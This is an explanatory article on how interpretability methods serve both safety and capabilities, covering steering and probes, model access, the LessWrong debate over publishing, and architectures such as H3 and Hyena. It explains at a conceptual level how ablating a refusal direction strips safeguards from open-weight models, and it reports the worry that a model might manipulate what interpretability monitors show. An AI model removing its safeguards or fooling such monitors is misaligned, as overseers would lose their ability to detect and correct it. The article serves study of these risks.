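# Dual-use effects of interpretability research

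## Interpretability methods and the ways they can be used

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. A neural network is a program that learns from data by adjusting the connections between many simple units. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the procedures that the trained network follows, and they only partly understand them. Much of the interest in interpretability comes from people concerned with safety, who hope to catch deception that a model's answers do not reveal, remove dangerous knowledge, or predict how a model will act in untested situations.

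Interpretability methods work the same way whatever the user's motive. A technique that locates the internal basis of a behaviour helps anyone who wants more of the behaviour, less of it, or the same amount at lower cost. Export-control law uses the term "dual-use" for goods with both civilian and military applications, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the field's techniques "inherently dual-use". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) broadly defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to accomplish other practical goals with it. The paper's examples of such goals include improved network design, so by this definition a finding that made models more capable but did nothing for safety would still count as a success.

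### Weights, activations and layers

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. Training changes the weights, but once it stops they stay fixed and are the same for every user. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input, so they vary from sentence to sentence and word to word.

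A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two main parts. An attention module moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in, so the vector h after a given layer is

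h(after) = h(before) + attention update + MLP update.

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer adds to the stream, a person with access to it can also add or subtract a vector, and the later layers will process the result like any other.

Reading a model's internals means recording its activations or inspecting its weights to work out what they represent, and writing means changing the activations or weights. A change to the activations lasts for one run, whereas a change to the weights is permanent and is included in every copy of the edited model.

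A single neuron, which is one entry in the activation vector, is often hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to images of cats and to images of cars. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons in overlapping patterns. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors in activation space that each track a concept, such as formality. They hope to measure a concept along its direction and change it by moving the activations along that direction. Barez and colleagues treat this linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

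### Reading, steering and ablation in a small example

Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a researcher runs a set of formal texts and a set of informal ones through a model and averages the activations at one layer. The formal average is (2.2, 2.6, 1) and the informal average is (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (1.2, 1.6, 0), a vector of length 2, and dividing by that length gives a unit direction for formality:

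d = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) describes this construction for writing styles in general. An earlier method, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), needs only one pair of contrasting prompts, such as one for love and one for hate.

Now a new sentence arrives and produces the activation h = (2, 1, 3). To read its formality, the researcher takes the dot product, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up:

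h · d = (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) + (3 × 0) = 2.0.

This number is meaningful only in comparison with known texts. Formal texts average 3.4 on the same scale and informal texts average 1.4. The new sentence falls below the midpoint of 2.4, so the rule labels it informal. This kind of rule is called a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from activations. Researchers usually use a training algorithm to choose the direction and threshold from labelled examples.

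Steering changes activations while a model runs in order to change its behaviour. To make the output more formal, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction, here 1.5 times d:

h + 1.5d = (2.9, 2.2, 3).

The reading along d is now 3.5, about that of a typical formal text, and the third entry has not changed. Subtracting the same amount would push the model towards slang. The amount to add has to be found by trial, since the effect depends on how the later layers process the altered vector. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) includes a real version of this experiment, in which strong steering towards informality produced strings such as "kinda kinda lol" instead of sentences.

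Ablation removes a component or a direction from a model's computation to see, or cause, the resulting change. For a direction, one subtracts exactly as much of it as the activation contains:

h − (h · d)d = (2, 1, 3) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3).

Ablation sets the reading along d to zero for every input, so this direction no longer gives the later layers any information about whether a text is formal or informal. A reading of zero does not represent a neutral tone, because both the formal and the informal texts scored well above zero before ablation.

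An engineer can also make this change permanent by editing the weights. Every layer adds an update to the residual stream, so the engineer can edit the weights to produce updates with no d component. The result is an ordinary model file that runs without special software, which matters when the direction d tracks refusal of harmful requests rather than formality.

### What the methods do and do not reveal

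Probes are the oldest of these tools, and work with them flourished between 2016 and 2019. They take little compute, but their results are easy to overinterpret. A probe that detects formality with high accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore it, and a sufficiently flexible probe can pick up accidental patterns in the data. Barez and colleagues describe one check, which is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. Another is to ablate the probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A change shows that the model was relying on something along that direction, but if nothing changes, the result is inconclusive because the network may also hold the information elsewhere.

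Steering is a more direct causal test and also a means of control. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that one fixed vector can be used in many contexts, although its effect varies between them. Barez and colleagues are more pessimistic about deployment because vectors built from one dataset often lose their effect on related tasks without producing an error message.

Both probes and steering vectors of this kind start from a concept that the researcher has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations. It is an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once, where a feature is one unit of the re-expression and ideally matches one human concept. An encoder turns the activation h into a long list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds h by adding up the corresponding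 directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths).

The first term keeps the rebuilt activation close to the original. The second penalises the use of many features, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. People, or more often other language models, then label each feature from the texts that activate it most. The direction of a labelled feature can be used for reading, steering and ablation in the same way as d above.

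By the middle of 2024, researchers could train SAEs on models with billions of parameters, and some groups have released trained SAEs so that others don't have to pay to train their own. The labels on SAE features need caution, because Barez and colleagues warn that many features may be illusory or play no causal role, and that an SAE can reconstruct an activation well using a different computation from the model's. This may hardly matter to an engineer who only wants to change a model's tone, as long as the steering works. It matters a great deal to a safety team that wants to certify the absence of deception, because that requires a higher standard of understanding.

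### Who has access to a model's internals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) borrows terms from software testing to describe what people can do with different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a person can send inputs and examine outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs. White-box access includes the model's weights and activations, as well as the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on new data). The paper's table of methods lists mechanistic interpretability as possible only with white-box access.

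An ordinary customer of a closed service has black-box access, so she can ask the model to write formally but cannot add a vector to its residual stream to make it do so. She can still use interpretability research indirectly, because an attack developed on one model sometimes works on another, and she needs only queries to try it.

The developer of a closed model has full access to its internals and decides who else gets access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) applies the same three levels to outside evaluators, whose access might range from only querying the model to seeing its full activations. Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate arrangement where an auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

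Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter an open-weight model, one whose trained weights are public. They can do nearly everything to the finished model that its developer can, though often without the training data or internal documentation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists properties that set these models apart, including that the developer can neither withdraw access after release nor monitor use. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers of the leading closed models often combine safety training with content classifiers and enforce usage policies. These protections do little for an open-weight model, because a person running a downloaded copy can leave out the classifiers, has no account to suspend, and can edit the weights that hold the safety training. The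 stakes rise as public models become more capable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary ones.

### Four routes beyond safety

First, interpretability can help developers build better or cheaper models. Sharkey and colleagues list improved training and improved inference (the running of a finished model) among the field's goals, alongside monitoring and control. If researchers find out which parts of a network contribute most to its performance, engineers may be able to strengthen those parts or remove others, and some findings have influenced the design of later architectures. Developers could also train on internals, using signals from a model's activations to decide what the model learns. Developers are best placed to benefit from these uses because they control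 training, but any developer can use a published design idea.

Interpretability methods can also weaken safeguards, which are protective measures such as a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. If that tendency depends on a direction in the model's activations, someone with an open-weight model can subtract the direction, and experiments have shown that this works in practice. Barez and colleagues point out that steering vectors can induce harmful behaviour as easily as they suppress it, and that methods for correcting a model's factual errors can also insert false information.

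The third route is the exposure of private information. Activations carry traces of the text that produced them and of what the model has inferred about the writer. Barez and colleagues list auditing for encoded sensitive information as one proper use of a probe. Whoever operates the model can also run the same probe on customers' conversations to profile them, and the customers cannot see the activations.

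The fourth route, commercial control of behaviour, need not harm anyone. A company might want its assistant to be cheerful, brief or unwilling to discuss competitors, and might find steering more reliable than written instructions. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical assistant that abandons sound advice whenever the patient objects, and show how a steering vector could make it maintain that advice. Reversing the vector's sign would make the assistant flatter its users more than it did originally. Only the developer, or a firm hosting an open-weight model, could make such changes.

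### Weighing the effects

A capability externality is an unintended contribution of safety research to making AI systems more capable. Whether the research was worth doing also depends on its differential effect, which is how much it advances safety relative to capabilities. For example, a technique that brings forward a reliable deception detector by two years and a cheaper training method by two months has a capability externality, but its differential effect still favours safety. These time gains are very hard to estimate for a real paper.

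Marginal uplift is what a method adds beyond what people could already do without it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea, defining the marginal risk of a model by comparison with existing models and other technologies. The baseline matters particularly for safeguards, because fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can by itself revive behaviour that safety training had suppressed. The uplift from editing out a direction is therefore whatever the edit saves in cost, skill or damage to the model compared with fine-tuning, which is less than the full difference between a model that refuses and one that does not.

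Evidence about the dual-use effects of interpretability research comes from arguments, the history of technical ideas, and controlled experiments. Arguments can identify a mechanism by which research helps or harms, and can show which assumption two camps disagree about, but they cannot show how large the effect is. Tracing the history of an idea may establish that engineers took a design from an interpretability paper, but citations cannot prove whether they would have found it anyway six months later. Controlled experiments provide much stronger evidence of causation, but only for the models and conditions tested, and they do not show whether anyone does the same thing outside the laboratory.

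Counts of altered models and steering tools in public circulation are evidence on that last point. They show that these exist and that people download them, but not what people do with them. A company's conduct is informative because products and engineering time cost money, though firms disclose selectively and a product announcement does not measure how well the method works. Publication policies show which results researchers and laboratories consider dangerous enough to withhold. Those judgments may be wrong, and another group may publish a result that one withholds.

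## Arguments over whether interpretability helps safety more than capabilities

Much of the public argument over whether interpretability helps safety more than capabilities took place in 2022 and 2023 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where people who worry about advanced AI discuss research. They usually use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend, and "capabilities research" to mean making systems more powerful. Almost all of them want interpretability research to continue, but they disagree about how much it also helps capabilities researchers and whether that is a reason to keep some of it private.

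### The order of discoveries

Nate Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, argues that interpretability will have to explain networks far better than it does now before it makes a real difference to safety, and that explanations that good would also help people build more capable models. He also argues that serious capability gains would start to arrive before the safety gains were large enough to prevent a disaster. If he is right on all three points, a successful field will at some point have to stop publishing and continue its research in private.

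Soares presents this order of events as a guess. He also thought the field in 2023 was not close to such insights and needed to grow, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. He proposed a network of researchers from different organisations who would share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He considered it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private.

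The argument depends mostly on the claim about order, for which the post gives no detailed reason. One possible reason is that a developer can benefit from partial understanding, for instance by removing a single wasteful component, while certifying that a model is not deceptive requires much more. This is less convincing for modest safety goals, because a probe that catches only half of a model's deceptive answers is still useful.

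One reader of the post argued that voluntary restraint would leave the fastest progress to teams that expect more capable systems to be aligned automatically, because the people most willing to hold back are those who think capabilities are dangerous. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), Elliot McKernon and Justin Shovelain consider a similar worry, that commercial researchers would do the work less cautiously if safety-minded people left the field. They suspect that there are already so many commercial researchers that the departures would change little.

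### Sorting dangerous projects from safer ones

McKernon and Shovelain also point readers to a May 2023 essay in which Nicholas Kross tried to identify which interpretability projects are dangerous. Kross assumes that a project does harm if it makes AI systems more capable without giving people more control over them. Seeing a model's reasoning more clearly does not by itself provide control, just as a better estimate of the angle of impact does not help a passenger in a car heading for a wall. Kross concludes that research is dangerous if it only observes models, and less dangerous if it helps people steer them.

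Kross shows how hard it is to avoid the problem by imagining an isolated interpretability laboratory. If the laboratory releases nothing, no developer can use its results for safety. If it shares them with a few leading developers, they will probably use them to make their models more capable, and if it publishes them, every developer can do the same.

Steering is less reassuring than Kross suggests, since reversing the sign of a steering vector can turn a correction into its opposite. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) also take nearly the opposite view from Kross on observation. They think detection methods such as probing carry less risk than foundational insights because detection methods seldom greatly affect how people design or train models, while foundational insights might. Their view of observation seems more accurate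 than Kross's, at least as long as developers do not train on what a probe detects.

McKernon and Shovelain think it is safer to uncover an AI's values than its plans, because knowledge of its plans could help make it a better planner. They also prefer explanations meant for humans to ones an AI could use to improve itself. People who agree that some interpretability work is dangerous disagree about which work that is, which makes a general rule of caution difficult to apply.

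### One tech tree

Hobbhahn and Chan's post proposes that researchers share riskier results in mechanistic interpretability less widely. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to work out the procedures a network has learned. In the long discussion that followed, one commenter wrote that alignment and capability insights belong to "one tech tree", a term from strategy games for the chart of which discoveries unlock others. The commenter compared this to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for nuclear bombs and nuclear reactors.

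The commenter assumes that understanding a network improves people's ability to align it and to strengthen it in roughly the same proportion, and that aiming a powerful system at a chosen goal is harder than creating one. The commenter concludes that anyone who solves alignment will have worked out, perhaps by accident, most of what it takes to build a powerful AI. The commenter also doubts that researchers could pick out the safer insights in advance, since the uses of a discovery often become clear only years later.

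By this commenter's standard, real understanding would let someone rewrite AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, by hand in ordinary code. Lucius, one of the researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, similarly thinks that proper alignment probably requires enough understanding to write by hand a language model about as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. He expects such understanding to bring a high risk of massive capability gains, because researchers found current architectures mostly by poorly informed guesswork, and he sees little sign that these architectures are near the limit of what the hardware and data allow.

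If the two benefits do rise together, interpretability's harmless record so far is weak evidence that it will stay harmless. Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledge that it may have contributed little to capabilities only because it is too far behind the state of the art to contribute much to anything. They add that a few findings account for most of the impact in research, so five harmless publications are weak evidence about a sixth that turns out to be a breakthrough.

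The safety and capability benefits of interpretability could be proportional without being equal. If every advance gave three units of safety for each unit of capability, better tools would produce more of both, and the ratio would stay at three to one. The researcher Neel Nanda holds roughly this position. He expects the safety and capability value of interpretability to be closely correlated, but still thinks the field is far better on balance than most capabilities work.

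Stephen Casper questions the correlation in the same collection. He observes that many techniques for making networks more interpretable, such as forcing information through a narrow bottleneck, make them worse at their tasks. This is good evidence about networks that researchers redesign to be interpretable, but it has less bearing on what they learn by studying an ordinary network, which was the commenter's main concern.

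### Trial, error and the cost of training

Those who think the danger is small usually argue that most progress in AI came from enlarging models and trying design changes to see which helped. Hobbhahn and Chan broadly agree, and knew of only two recent capability papers that clearly drew on an interpretability finding. If capabilities researchers have done so well without understanding their models, a little more understanding should not change their progress much.

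A commenter on Soares's post explained how this could stop being true. The commenter had doubted that interpretability would lead to capability advances until a conversation with Oliver Habryka and others about the cost of experiments. As models grow, each training attempt becomes more expensive, so developers can afford fewer guesses and have more reason to look for insight. For example, a finding that rules out four of eight candidate designs saves $4 million if each design costs $1 million to test, and $40 million if each costs $10 million.

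But developers can try eight designs on small models and then train a large version of the best one. In that case, the finding saves them only the cost of four small experiments. The argument therefore works best for problems that appear only in large models.

The historical record also depends on what counts as interpretability. McKernon and Shovelain cite DeepMind's Chinchilla study as an insight that led directly to a more capable model. In that study, DeepMind worked out how model size should grow with available computing power. The study related performance to resources without examining activations, so it is not interpretability in the sense of explaining behaviour by internal workings.

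Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also defines interpretability broadly. He argues that all major innovations in AI came from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and he counts even informal analysis of this kind as interpretability work. He then responds to an argument based on the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's thesis that simple methods with more computing power always beat methods built on human knowledge. According to this argument, designs inspired by interpretability would lose out as models grew. Potts replies that insight can also produce simple, scalable designs, such as the improved way of representing word order that helped models handle very long texts.

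Under such a wide definition, interpretability has clearly advanced capabilities. Under a narrow definition, far fewer capability advances count, but researchers in that narrower field claim their work is especially important for safety. Using one definition to count capability gains and the other to count safety gains predetermines the answer.

### A small field among large ones

Another argument for openness is that few people work on interpretability and very many work on capabilities. A published finding might save each group some effort, but the same saving is a much larger share of the smaller group's total effort. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post concluded that publishing helps relative progress so much that only strong evidence of a special danger could outweigh the benefit, and did not think such evidence existed.

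An academic at the University of Melbourne argued that his machine learning colleagues will publish something regardless, and that some will move from capabilities research to interpretability if it is interesting and prestigious. Open publication would then change how many researchers work in each field, as well as what they know.

Hobbhahn and Chan point out that most readers of a widely circulated paper care more about capabilities than about alignment. In a comment, James Payor thought that improving a model is easier than understanding it, so capabilities researchers will tend to use a finding first. In his account, interpretability helps people understand the networks they have, which gives capabilities researchers room to build larger and more complicated ones.

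The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, commenting on Soares's post, disagreed with treating interpretability as a series of insights. 1a3orn argued that much of the field's output is software, which improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and make small changes, and that secrecy would prevent this. A private group might make a single great discovery that solves interpretability, but it could hardly develop a standard software package that every engineer uses to inspect models.

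1a3orn conceded that such a package would probably speed up capabilities, but argued that, five years on, a world where capabilities are six months further ahead and everyone can easily inspect their models would be better than one where capabilities come six months later and nobody has the tools. This assumes that people would use the tools to check models as well as to improve them. A commenter in the other discussion replied that a person can assemble well-understood parts into a powerful system and still not understand the system.

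### The defender's advantage

Hobbhahn (2022), in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, argues that interpretability is mostly like a vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses. The comparison comes from biosecurity, where some defensive research begins by creating the threat. Scientists who make a virus more dangerous in order to develop a vaccine have certainly produced a dangerous virus, but the vaccine may not work, or a small change to the virus may defeat it. A broad vaccine has better prospects because it protects against many threats and nobody has to create a new one to develop it.

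Hobbhahn gives six reasons to think interpretability helps safety more than capabilities. The most important is that safety researchers can act on a new tool immediately, for instance by switching off a model that it shows to be dangerous, whereas capabilities researchers must still work out how to use what they learn to improve a model. Interpretability research does not require anyone to create new capabilities, and researchers can study a model without deploying it. The methods are fairly general, so lessons from one type of network often apply to another. Fast, automated tools might one day allow developers to respond to dangerous behaviour during training, although Hobbhahn is unsure how realistic this is. He also thinks that alignment more or less requires interpretability, while capabilities research does not, since an engineer can keep trying changes until the score goes up.

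The last reason is the strongest because it concerns marginal uplift. If capabilities researchers have a good alternative to interpretability and safety researchers have none, a new method adds more to safety even when both groups use it equally. This reason is also the one most weakened by rising training costs, which make the capabilities researchers' alternative worse.

The safety benefits may not be immediate. Developers who have a tool that reveals deception may still not know how to train an honest model, and a company may not want to switch off a product because of a new tool's results. The biological comparison is also imperfect, because making a vaccine does not strengthen the virus, while researchers can use what they learn from studying a network to build a stronger one. Hobbhahn acknowledges this and warns that a detailed study of a single phenomenon may have almost no defender's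 advantage. He expects the worst cases to be those where researchers understand a system well enough to improve it but not well enough to know why it improved.

One commenter was unsure whether any reason except the last would hold for the tools available once AI reaches human level. The commenter argued that a highly capable model trained on the whole internet will have descriptions of every published tool in its training data, and might learn to manipulate what the tools show. In that case, publishing a tool would harm safety without helping any capabilities researcher. Hobbhahn's account of dual use omits this risk because it considers only what people do with the tools.

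### Doubts about the safety benefit

All of these arguments depend on interpretability having a substantial safety benefit. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie disputed that benefit in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). His central premise was that nearly any practical goal of interpretability can probably be achieved better without it. He thought that using it to audit models for deception, the main hope of many researchers, was out of reach. Finding a feature for lying would not show that a model is deceptive, because having a concept of lying, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. He added that interpretability might be harmful, since successful methods would also be useful for capabilities. If the safety benefit is close to zero, even a small contribution to capabilities would advance capabilities more than safety.

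Richard Ngo objected in the comments that this is the wrong way to judge new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before understanding what it was, and that interpretability seemed the best available route to a principled understanding of neural networks. This is a fair defence of basic research, but it can't show that interpretability helps safety more than capabilities, because by the same reasoning its most important uses for capabilities are also impossible to foresee.

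Around the start of 2025, Segerie reviewed his own claims. He withdrew most of his worry about dual use, and said he had been basically wrong to claim that useful interpretability would become too dangerous to publish. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, but he doubted that they would improve capabilities much even if they became useful. It seemed to him easier to use interpretability to remove a capability than to add one. He remained somewhat uncertain about capability externalities, and would not be very surprised if interpretability one day led to a new kind of model that learns from much less data.

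Segerie kept most of his doubts about interpretability's value for safety. He said "out of reach" was too strong a description of deception audits, and he was more hopeful about steering and probes. But he still could not name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat established methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. His revised complaint is therefore more about waste than danger. He thinks too many junior researchers work on interpretability when other safety work would achieve more.

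Potts, who argues for more interpretability research, makes a related admission. He lists several cases where interpretability improved models but says he has no success story for safety, which together imply that the research has so far helped capabilities more than safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and the company corrected it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals played a part. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, likewise says that maps of features have generally worked no better than simpler methods for tasks such as lie detection, though it also reports that the field has begun to feel exciting again.

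### A toy calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the sizes of the fields. Suppose that a result saves safety researchers s = 50 person-years of work and saves capabilities researchers c = 1,000. In terms of labour, it helps capabilities twenty times as much. But if there are N people in a field, they complete N person-years of work each year, so the result brings safety forward by s/N(safety) years and capabilities forward by c/N(capabilities) years. With 100 people working on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, these come to

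50/100 = 0.5 years, or 6 months, for safety, and

1,000/10,000 = 0.1 years, or 1.2 months, for capabilities.

The result favours safety whenever the capabilities field is more than c/s = 20 times as large as the safety field.

| Safety researchers | Capabilities researchers | Safety comes sooner by | Capabilities come sooner by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 6 months | 1.2 months |
| 500 | 10,000 | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |
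| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.6 months | 1.2 months |

The result is the same in every row, and only the number of safety researchers changes. So if people publish to attract others to the field and succeed, the small-field argument for publishing the next result becomes weaker.

The small-field argument fails altogether if the result is a tool of the kind 1a3orn described. Suppose that a new debugging package makes every safety researcher 5% faster and every capabilities researcher 10% faster. Head counts no longer matter, since everyone in both fields speeds up. What matters now is how much work remains and whether there is a deadline. Let safety methods be 58 months from completion, and let models be 60 months from a threshold beyond which an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe. Without the tool, safety is ready two months early. With the tool, the two dates become

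58/1.05 = 55.2 months for safety, and

60/1.10 = 54.5 months for the threshold.

Safety now arrives about three weeks late, although the tool has brought it forward by almost three months.

If there is no such threshold, and AI causes harm through a steady flow of accidents and misuse, the same tool may be well worth publishing. Safety methods prevent some harm every month they are available, so having them earlier is a benefit in itself. Whether to publish then depends on how that benefit compares with the harms and benefits of having stronger models 5.5 months sooner.

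A threshold also matters less when the race is not close. If safety needed only 40 months, it would be ready in time with or without the tool. If it needed 90, even the result in the first row of the table would not help, because safety would be ready after 84 months and the threshold would be reached after 58.8. McKernon and Shovelain consider the case where a very powerful AI will arrive regardless. The threshold date is then fixed, so the capability gain does no further damage and any safety gain is worth having.

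None of these figures is an estimate. Progress is not really proportional to the number of researchers, and nobody knows whether there is a threshold or how far away it is.

### What each side predicts

If Soares is right, capability gains from interpretability should be rare while the tools are poor and become common as the tools improve. Developers of leading models should also find serious uses for the tools in design and training before safety teams can depend on them. The tech-tree argument implies a stricter prediction, that the methods that help safety most should also help capabilities most, and researchers should seldom find a large gain in one without the other. The argument from training costs implies that interest in internal diagnosis will grow fastest at the companies with the most expensive training runs.

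If Hobbhahn is right, the delay should run in the other direction, with new tools entering safety work quickly and capability uses appearing only after further engineering. Those who credit past progress to tinkering and scale should expect designs inspired by interpretability to remain uncommon in leading models, or to disappear as models grow. If 1a3orn is right, widely used public tools should improve faster than private ones, and a good share of the public tools' users should be checking models for problems. Segerie would expect simpler methods to keep matching interpretability at most safety tasks.

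Up to 2023, interpretability tools were weak and had little effect on either safety or capabilities. That record is consistent with all of these views, so it doesn't show which is right. The worry that interpretability advances capabilities would gain support if the designers of a leading model relied on an interpretability finding and would not have reached the same design by trial and error. It would be strong evidence against the tech-tree argument if a method clearly outperformed the alternatives at catching deception, and developers tried and failed to use it to improve performance.

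## Interpretability findings that changed model architecture and efficiency

Bereska and Gavves write that interpretability research historically had little impact on AI capabilities, but list three recent exceptions. Studies of induction heads, a type of attention component, inspired new architectures. The logit lens, a way of reading a model's unfinished predictions, inspired faster text generation. The third exception is scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data. Potts adds research on how attention distributes its weight, which has led to several designs since 2023.

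An interpretability finding deserves credit for a design if the finding came first, the paper that introduced the design cites the finding as a reason, and the design would have been less likely without it. Readers can check the first two conditions from dates and citations, but the third requires judgement. The most useful evidence for judging it is whether someone reached the same design without using the finding.

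Published papers can overstate or understate how much interpretability has influenced model design. Researchers write their introductions after they know what worked, so a finding they cite as inspiration may have mattered little at the time. Developers of closed models seldom explain their design choices, so an internal finding could shape a leading model without outsiders knowing.

### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

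An attention module contains several heads, each of which picks out different information from earlier in the text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, then when "Ada" appears again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for most of a transformer's in-context learning, its ability to pick up patterns from the text it is given.

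Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by reading the text in order and carrying forward a memory of fixed size:

new memory = A × old memory + B × input

output = C × new memory + D × input.

Here A, B, C and D are matrices, most of which the model learns in training. The computation required grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 these models were still clearly worse than transformers at predicting language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the work on induction heads to find out why.

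The researchers gave small two-layer models two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a special marker appears early in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by the key "a", and has to answer "2". They also trained larger models on web text and measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

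| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 (state space) | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer attention | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that existing state space models lacked two abilities: remembering a token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens from different places in the text. They built H3 to supply both. One part of H3 is a state space model whose matrix shifts every entry of the memory down by one place at each step, so the memory holds a log of recent tokens. Another part can hold an item for the rest of the text. H3 multiplies signals together before and after the long-term part, and these multiplications act as comparisons:

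output = Q × long-term memory(recent log of K × V),

where Q, K and V are three different projections of the input, as in attention. Suppose that the text contains the pair "a 3". When "3" arrives, the recent log shows that the previous token was "a", so the inner product lets "3" into the long-term memory. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q releases the "3".

Results on the artificial tasks only partly predicted results on real language. Gated State Spaces did much worse than S4D on induction but slightly better on web text. Keeping ordinary attention in two of the twelve layers also mattered a great deal. With those two layers, H3 reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the transformer. Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8, so H3's induction-based design gave it an advantage of only 0.2 points when both models had some attention.

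In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended the tasks, for instance by enlarging the vocabulary to see how quickly performance fell. They describe their test suite as grounded in mechanistic interpretability and cite Olsson and colleagues as part of the evidence that language models use only a small portion of what attention can do. Hyena replaces attention with alternating rounds of multiplication and long convolution, a weighted sum that can reach back over the whole text. H3 is the special case with two rounds. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation. It ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000.

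H3 and Hyena clearly meet the conditions on dates and citations, and probably meet the remaining one. Fu and colleagues borrowed the idea of multiplying signals, which came from linear attention, an older substitute for attention that uses less compute. Associative recall also came from other research, and they might have found the weakness with recall alone. But S4D scored 86% on recall and only 35.6% on induction, so the induction task probably made the weakness easier to see. The diagnosis also took little compute, because the researchers needed only two-layer models.

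Neither H3 nor Hyena has displaced attention in leading language models. Tri Dao, one of H3's lead authors, developed Mamba with Albert Gu in 2023, and it became the better-known state space model. Mixing a few attention layers with many that need less compute has lasted better than H3 itself. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from 2025, uses full attention in only one layer out of four.

### The logit lens and early exit

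The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped early. A researcher takes the residual stream vector after a middle layer and converts it into token probabilities the same way the model normally does after its last layer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method on LessWrong in 2020. The model's final prediction is often already ranked first well before the last layer, which suggests that the remaining layers are unnecessary for that token.

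*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) presents CALM, a system that computes a confidence score after each layer of a language model. Once the score passes a threshold, CALM outputs the token and skips the remaining layers. Computing later tokens may still require the vectors that the skipped layers would have produced, so CALM uses copies of the last computed vector in their place.

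The researchers first tested how much computation early exit could save by using an ideal version that always stopped at the earliest layer whose top choice matched the final layer's. On news summaries, an eight-layer model needed an average of 1.53 layers per token, and its quality score fell from 38.32 to 38.24. In real use, the final layer's choice is not available in advance, so CALM decides when to stop using confidence scores, with thresholds that keep the expected loss of quality within a limit chosen by the user. It generated text up to about three times as fast as the full model.

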